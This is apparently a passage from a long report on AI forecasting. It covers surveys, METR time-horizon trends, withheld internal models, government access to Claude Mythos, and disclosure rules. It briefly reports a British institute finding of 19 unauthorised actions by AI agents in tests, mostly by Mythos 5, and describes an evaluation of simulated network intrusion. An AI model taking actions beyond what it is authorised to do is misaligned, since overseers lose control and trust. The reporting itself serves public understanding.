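This is only a rough natural experiment, because different people answered before and after the preview. The organisers recruited volunteers through social media, a mailing list and personal contacts, and those who answered in January may have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. The organisers also updated the reference scores while the survey was open, so some later respondents may have been reacting to the survey form rather than to OpenAI's announcement.

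Even so, a difference in optimism alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 10% to 50%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who finished third, answered on 13 December, a week before o3 made its most surprising jump, which was on FrontierMath. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had expected too much progress on nearly every other benchmark, but her FrontierMath forecast was too low. The final rankings also suggest that the preview was informative. A third of the ranked forecasters had answered before it, but the positions that the AI Futures Project gives for its own staff imply that only eight of the top 41 had.

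The preview therefore moved forecasts a long way and, on FrontierMath, brought them about three times closer to the actual result. It also made people overshoot. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, but the organisers settled the question using Epoch AI's tests, in which no version of o3 scored above about 19%. This difference accounts for perhaps half of the ten-point overshoot. The person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis had predicted in May 2025 that scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later blamed that prediction partly on reading too much into o3.

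OpenAI's reported score for o3 may also have influenced forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the 71.7% score because it was the best of five attempts at each problem. Some respondents still started from that figure and reasoned that scores would soon approach the maximum.

### Expecting developers to stay silent

The survey's worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, many thought that a high score would suggest dangerous hacking ability and bring more scrutiny, so laboratories would prefer not to report one. But Anthropic reported a score of 82% for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

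These respondents were forecasting which scores would become public, and someone can expect secrecy without thinking that models are weak. But the median misled anyone who took it as an estimate of how well AI would be able to hack. A forecaster who suspects concealment should lower the forecast of what developers will publish, but keep the estimate of what their models can do unchanged or even raise it. Otherwise, suspicion of developers lowers capability forecasts, as a lowball estimate from a developer would, even if no developer has said anything misleading.

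Suspicion of this kind may have affected answers to another question. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the median respondent gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI judges that it did. Some respondents had probably expected OpenAI to understate the danger, but Epoch AI doubts that this was the main reason for the low forecast. OpenAI had the same incentive to understate risks in cybersecurity and model autonomy, yet respondents gave rises there a 60% and a 65% chance, and both happened. For biology, respondents seem to have underestimated how much AI could help a novice.

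### Out-of-date starting points

Some of the Cybench error came from an incorrect baseline, not from anyone's opinion of developers. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already recorded a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1.

The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, from 35% to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error to ten points. Those ten points would be due to expected secrecy, to respondents who thought the tasks were too hard for AI, and to ordinary uncertainty. The starting figure explains at most half the error, since some respondents may have estimated the final level without using it.

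The revenue question can be broken down in the same way. The organisers showed respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same multiple of the December total would have been $21.8 billion, so the old figure explains about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

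Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did, compared with 70% for Cybench and 77% for FrontierMath. Respondents expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI within 12 months. It is hard to attribute that underestimate to developers playing down AI's capabilities.

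### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Forecasters were underestimating AI before most of the public had heard of OpenAI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They debated and made predictions, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

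AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Asked beforehand when this would happen, superforecasters gave that date a 2.3% chance and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Participants also underestimated AI's performance on three benchmarks.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
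|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Altman's attempts to calm expectations of GPT-4 and AGI came later, so they can't explain these errors. The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general either. They expected direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, to be at least 30 times bigger by 2024 than it was, and they were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen.

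Secrecy may have played a small part. GPT-4 and the first Claude model existed but were unreleased when the tournament ended. Participants who had seen either model would probably have raised their forecasts for MMLU. But GPT-4 was far below olympiad standard, so seeing it would have done much less to correct the olympiad forecast, which was the furthest off. The main cause was probably that participants misjudged how quickly AI was improving. Across all 38 questions the institute has scored, including those on other subjects, the participants as individuals failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

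### How much experts believe developers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute has run since June 2025, shows that forecasters generally don't adopt developers' predictions when no new evidence comes with them. *Introducing LEAP* contrasts Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years with the median expert's forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030. The experts' forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems also look cautious compared with Amodei's talk of Nobel-level intellect by about 2027.

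Discounting developers' predictions would have served the experts well when Amodei spoke about code or Musk about superintelligence, but it did not in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve one of the prize problems by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. AI helped solve one more than a decade before that date.

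People have used a well-known figure from the panel to compare experts with developers, but it is easy to misread. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality by 2030. In that scenario, AI would outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The experts' answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of the scenario happening. An expert who was nearly certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the scenario would give the same answer as one who was only guessing. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the problem.

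The panel also provides a weak test of whether insiders know more. Of its 76 members from the AI industry, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Industry members as a group did not forecast differently from economists, computer scientists or policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. If private information greatly helped forecast 2030 or 2040, industry members' forecasts should differ more from the others. But the 20 at those companies may have been too few to affect the industry average, and some may have kept what they knew to themselves.

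Experts and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact. In spring 2026, the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Because the same people answered twice, this is a cleaner comparison than the one around the o3 preview, but there were nine months of news between the surveys, so nobody can attribute the rise to any one announcement.

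### Mathematics in 2026

In new forecasts published in January 2026, Cotra expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year and thought it would probably solve the hardest problem in that summer's olympiad. She was about 80% confident that it would not be able to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By 10 August, the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded his bet that AI would not do much the same thing, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

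Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were much further out. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Despite OpenAI's results that autumn, the forecast was still around 2035 just before Alpöge published his proof. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their predictions, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the forecast suggested, though not close to 2026.

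After the proof, forecasters moved in the opposite direction. The P versus NP problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. On a real-money prediction market, the estimated chance of someone settling it before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

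This resembles what happened after the o3 preview. In both cases a developer announced a surprising success, and forecasters sharply raised their predictions for closely related tasks, possibly by too much. They had made little allowance for such a success beforehand, even when the developer's staff were predicting rapid progress. Forecasters therefore seem to respond much more to results than to developers' predictions. A developer that wanted to keep expectations low would do so more effectively by withholding results than by predicting slow progress.

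Withheld results can mislead anyone forecasting an announcement, because the event behind it may already have happened. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05%. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist. Human forecasters can make the same mistake. Studying every public model carefully would not have helped them in the days between Alpöge's discovery and its publication.

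### Extrapolating from independent measurements

Forecasters who don't want to rely on developers can extend a trend that someone else has measured. The most popular such trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR first published the series in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

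Extending METR's trend line worked well around the launch of GPT-5, and would have brought a forecaster closer than believing Altman's comparison of the model with a PhD-level expert. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for expecting models to reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was two and a quarter hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a great leap.

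The trend then steepened. In early 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates of the doubling time from five and a half months, one to four months and the other to four and a half (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They still considered the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

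Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to extrapolate from a trend when the trend changes. On 14 January, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 then measured about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by 5 March she considered her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

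In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's first forecast now looks closer to the measured results than her correction does, although METR has changed the tasks and some unreleased models may do better.

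The measurements are rough. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

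Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that equal distances along METR's line do not always represent equal progress. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

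### How withheld models distort the trend

Forecasters who rely on independent measurements such as METR's still depend on developers' choices, because METR can measure only the models it can use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, though METR may take some time to test them and may skip some. The resulting trend therefore describes released models, which may be much less capable than the models developers have internally.

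Suppose the horizon doubles every d months and the best public model is always L months behind the best internal one. The internal model's horizon is then longer by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

If the doubling time d is four months, a lag of two months makes the internal horizon about 1.4 times as long as the public one. A lag of seven months, like GPT-4's, makes it about 3.4 times as long. A constant lag doesn't affect the slope of the trend, so forecasts of the next public model can still be accurate. But if the lag grows from two months to six over a year, public models make only eight months' progress in twelve, and forecasters will measure a doubling time of six months when the true one is four. If developers later release what they have been holding back, progress will seem to jump.

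The expert panel ran into this problem in spring 2026. From 20 April to 11 May, it asked for forecasts of the longest horizon that a model would reach by the end of the year, this time counting tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February.

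Applying the old seven-month doubling time to 1.5 hours gives almost exactly the experts' forecast. The table shows what they would have predicted if they had used a more recent doubling time, started from Mythos Preview, or done both, assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

| Starting point on 20 April | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
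| 1.5 hours (best figure available) | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours (Mythos Preview) | 7.1 hours | 13.3 hours |

The missing model and the outdated trend each account for roughly a doubling. The experts may have reached their figure in some other way, and a forecast that starts from Mythos Preview could overshoot, since that model was above the trend. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so the experts could have allowed for it, but they had no measurement of it on the scale the question used.

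The 2026 AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January, will provide another test. Respondents forecast the doubling time of METR's time horizon over the year, and the organisers will settle the question with data up to 31 December. Traders in a parallel Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, have put the chance of a figure below four months at about 53%.

Forecasters can use developers' own data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers. Anthropic's staff had reported an average speedup of 4 times in an internal survey in April, while a METR study of programmers outside the company had found 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The forecaster settled on 2 times.

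The forecaster discounted the growth rate in a similar way. The figure in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. Subtracting one from each, to count only the gain from AI, gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. Allowing for Mythos being above trend lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months, and the forecaster finally chose five. These corrections are sensible, but they depend heavily on judgement, and Anthropic decided which surveys outsiders would see. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises a similar doubt about a combined benchmark index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. It suggests that the company may work harder on the tests it uses internally, which would raise its scores above those Epoch AI would measure.

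An independent evaluator with access to unreleased models avoids some of these problems, but its findings can take time to reach forecasters. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. At the current doubling time, the best time horizon would have grown by about a third in that period.

Such an evaluator may also be unable to share its evidence. Anthropic gave METR much more internal information than usual for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards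 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. They could check little of the evidence themselves and had to rely on METR's judgement.

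## What policymakers learn, and which disclosure rules would help

Forecasters can usually study a model only after its developer publishes something about it. Some officials learn about a model earlier, through private briefings or government testers. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

### What officials knew about Mythos

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos on 24 February. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by 29 March the company was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. That was nine days before the announcement, but 33 days after staff began using it and three days after Fortune had revealed its existence. The warnings may have started well before Axios heard of them.

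Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before releasing the model, according to The Hill's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other vital services from hackers. The official would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

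The administration's first response was quick. About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms about how to respond to cyberattacks (Varghese, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, 2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026).

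Britain had better information than a briefing provides because its AI Security Institute received early access to Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that government organisations had already tested the model. The institute had been raising its expectations before Mythos. In November 2025, it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports.

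The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute warned that its simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so it could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. The evaluation gave British officials a measured comparison with earlier models, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's description.

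Many US agencies waited much longer to try the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, still could not use it. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had received full access about a week earlier but had no clear White House instructions on what to do with it. The Federal Reserve went at least three months without access after warning the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Anthropic briefed federal agencies' technology chiefs on 7 and 8 May and members of a House committee in mid-May (Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026)).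 The House briefing came more than a month after the public announcement.

Lead time is the interval between outsiders learning of a capability and its effects reaching them. If it began on 29 March and ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, US officials had at least 72 days. CISA did not have the model for most of that time. An earlier warning would have helped, but the government was also slow to use the warning it had.

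One reason was that officials had expected less. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, told The Hill that some officials had predicted in summer 2025 that AI would plateau, and that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". GPT-5 had a disappointing launch that summer, and overselling the model may have lowered officials' expectations more than any low forecast did.

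Anthropic tried to raise officials' expectations. It had something to gain, since a company at odds with the Pentagon benefits if the rest of the government thinks its technology is indispensable. But the British tests support the substance of the warning, and nothing in this case suggests that Anthropic understated the model's capabilities to officials.

### How governments learn about models now

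The main US body for testing AI models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same in spring 2026, after Mythos.

All of this access is voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers received its models at several stages of development. A year later, it declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Only selected US organisations could use that model, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which the institute did test. A few weeks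 before Mythos 5.1 came out, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. That timing would worry people who depend on the institute's findings, although the British government said the institute and Anthropic were still working closely together.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another voluntary channel. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

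Some customers were trying Mythos by 26 March. If the government had to get access thirty days before customers, Anthropic would have had to provide it by 24 February, the day Anthropic's own staff began using the model, or make those customers wait.

The channel is less voluntary in practice than the order implies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said this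 kind of government-approved access should not become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

The public can't see how the pre-release review works. The government finished the framework for the order by its August deadline but would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents, and on 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The government had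 some reason to hide details that would show which abilities it could detect, but forecasters also cannot tell which models it has examined or, as with Astra, how much it influenced a release date.

State laws are compulsory but require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety rules, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months, but the public cannot obtain these summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety rules and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same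 time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Channel | Does it cover internal models? | What it reveals about the next model |
|---|---|---|
| US and British testing institutes | Yes, if the developer offers them | Testers may see an unfinished version; the public sees only what they publish |
| June 2026 US order | Yes, if the developer asks about a model under development or offers access | Officials may have weeks of warning; the public has none |
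| California's SB 53 | Partly, through confidential summaries of catastrophic risk | State officials may get clues; the public mostly waits for release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly if an internal model causes a reportable incident | Little, because a gain in ability is not an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Possibly, depending on what auditors examine | Little, because an annual audit mostly looks back |

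A year is a long time between audits. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, they will grow about tenfold in that year.

California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It could therefore apply to a developer that deliberately understated a model's ability to help make biological weapons. No similar rule prohibits a developer from understating its model's mathematical ability.

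### Whether legislators and investors hear different things

The record contains little sign that AI developers tell legislators that AI is progressing slowly while telling investors that it is progressing fast, though a developer that wanted both light regulation and a high share price might have reason to.

Testimony is a useful check because lying to Congress is a crime. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so legislators can sometimes learn about a next model by asking. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Even while opposing that requirement, he predicted that AI would be at least as big as the internet, which also suited a company that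 had announced a $40 billion funding round five weeks earlier.

Anthropic's messages about Mythos were consistent too. In a draft announcement that leaked in March 2026, the company wrote that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and it was warning officials about the same abilities at about the same time.

The contradictions critics have found mostly concern policy. Alex Bores, for example, complained that OpenAI opposed mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned about the dangers of AI. Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, told Axios that he wanted a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he said, adding that other companies lacked one too. His frank reply about incidents doesn't answer the complaint about audits.

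Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October. Politico obtained a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, a month after Amodei had called for slower progress and ten days before Anthropic published its plans for a share offering. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

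Critics can reasonably call a company hypocritical if it describes a serious danger and then lobbies for weak rules, but such a company has not understated what its models can do. If anything, it has made stronger rules easier to argue for. It would be managing expectations only if it described its models' capabilities differently to different audiences.

Outsiders can compare what a company tells investors and legislators more easily for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic now has to file regular reports for investors, which researchers can check against its testimony from the same months. OpenAI's presentations to investors are private, but a legislative committee could demand the forecasts in them to see whether they differ from what OpenAI has told legislators.

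### What securities law can reach

Securities law already covers the practice behind the comparison, although it is meant to protect investors rather than inform the public about AI. Its rules on equal disclosure, forecasts and false statements would affect AI developers differently.

Regulation Fair Disclosure, which ended most private guidance to stock analysts, has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November 2026. If the company tells analysts or large shareholders something important about a coming model, it must tell everyone. The rule does not apply to OpenAI, and it doesn't require a listed company to reveal anything it hasn't told investors. It also allows a company to share secrets with people who have agreed to keep them. In another limited preview, Anthropic could still let JPMorgan Chase's security team try the model first, although the bank could not trade on what the team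 learned.

Equal disclosure would therefore reduce one kind of selective preview, in which favoured investors get better information than the rest. It would do little about low public forecasts. Companies continued to guide analysts' forecasts down after the rule took effect in 2000, and Koh and colleagues' estimates suggest that they did so more often after 2002. Equal disclosure also would not stop a company from delaying an announcement, as long as it kept the news from everyone.

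The law is lenient about honest forecasts that turn out wrong. Since 1995, investors have generally been unable to sue a listed company over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic has more freedom to make forecasts now than it had in its October prospectus. It also does not cover private companies like OpenAI.

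This protection encourages companies to share what they expect, but it may also protect deliberately low forecasts. Several courts have treated the two conditions as alternatives, so enough warnings can protect a forecast even if the speaker did not believe it.

US law also prohibits false statements in connection with buying or selling shares, whether the company is private or listed. This includes statements that make a company seem less valuable than it is. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks. Shareholders who sold after the denials, and so missed the higher price in the merger, could sue. An AI developer that falsely denied having made a breakthrough could face the same claim, including from employees who sold shares in the meantime.

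Developers are usually safer from investor lawsuits if they publish nothing than if they publish selectively. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth. A developer that published only its best benchmark score might have told a half-truth if it implied that the score was typical.

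A lawsuit could produce the evidence that researchers lack, because investors could demand a developer's internal forecasts and emails. But they must first persuade a judge, without those documents, that they have a strong case. Investors also tend to sue after a share price falls, so developers risk more by promising too much than too little. Greater liability could therefore make developers' forecasts lower and vaguer. It would punish the worst false statements, but it would also discourage some honest ones.

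### Reporting new abilities before release

Securities law acts mainly on what companies choose to say, but rules could also require developers to report what they have found. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a Time article by Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed that a developer should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

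Under this rule, the public might have learned of Mythos's hacking ability up to 42 days earlier, depending on when Anthropic established that the model had it. The rule would also apply to models that a developer never releases, though perhaps not to one like Anthropic's Model 2, which was a noticeable improvement but might not have crossed any threshold in the company's plan.

Such a rule would do more than the others to limit selective previews and convenient timing. A developer could still choose when to release or demonstrate a model, but it could not hide a major ability until it suited the developer to reveal it. Developers would also find it harder to maintain low forecasts, because the public would soon learn about any model that exceeded them.

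One weakness of the rule is that the developer controls its own safety plan and could set the threshold high. It could also avoid testing whether a model crosses the threshold, and would then have nothing to report. In Dye's theory, a manager can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether the manager has any. The rule would therefore need to require tests at set points in training.

Early reporting also has serious drawbacks. Rivals would learn that an ability is achievable, which can be the most useful thing to know about it. They might then speed up their own work. Hackers and foreign governments would know when a developer had something worth stealing. Withholding the developer's name would not help much in a field with only a few leading companies.

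A sensible compromise would be for developers to report to a government body immediately and to the public after a fixed delay. The delay would give officials time to repair vital systems, and fixing its length would stop developers from choosing when the public finds out. Officials would have to keep the reports secret until then and not use them to favour particular companies, and it is harder to trust them to do this when the government won't publish its rules.

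In a milder proposal described by the James Madison Institute, Ball and Kevin Frazier suggest that developers give the Commerce Department's testers access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. This needs no new law, but it leaves out any model the developer doesn't plan to release.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory reporting on research automation. Such reports would give governments some information about future models, since a developer whose AI does more of its research may improve its next models faster. OpenAI had just published figures on its own use of agents, and a reporting law would make its rivals disclose theirs too. Hours of agent use are a poor measure of results, so a useful rule would define the tasks and require developers to report failures and how often people had to step in. Even then, the reports would reveal little about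 models' abilities in hacking or biology, and they might show competitors which kinds of automation were working.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Reporting rules work better if everyone measures the same thing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Liu (2026) gives some of the figures in *模型太强而不敢发布*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to the article, models below 0.8 had begun to make breakthroughs in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

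To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each piece that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the standard definition is:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_N)/N

A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance has an H of 2 and a perplexity of 4. A perfect model has an H of zero and a perplexity of 1.

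Perplexity in this sense can never be below 1, so the published figures must use another scale. If they are values of H, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right piece of text a probability of about 50%, GPT-4 about 53%, and a model at 0.8 about 57%. Very large improvements in ability would then accompany gains of only a few percentage points in prediction.

A developer can measure perplexity during training, long before release, and the same test would work for every company's models. Pachocki's proposal would therefore give outsiders some information about internal models. It would also make forecasts easier to check, because a forecast of "0.75 by next June" is clearly right or wrong, unlike one of "very small discoveries." According to Liu, Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published recently and said he hoped the industry could agree on common limits.

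Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That training can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

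OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports his first point. The company predicted the model's final loss, which is closely related to perplexity, better than it predicted some of the model's abilities.

How developers would game the measure depends on its use. If investors treated low perplexity as a sign of progress, a developer could lower it by training on text similar to the test. If governments used perplexity to cap AI, developers would have a new reason to make their models look weaker than they are. They could raise perplexity by stopping the first stage of training early and relying on reinforcement learning instead.

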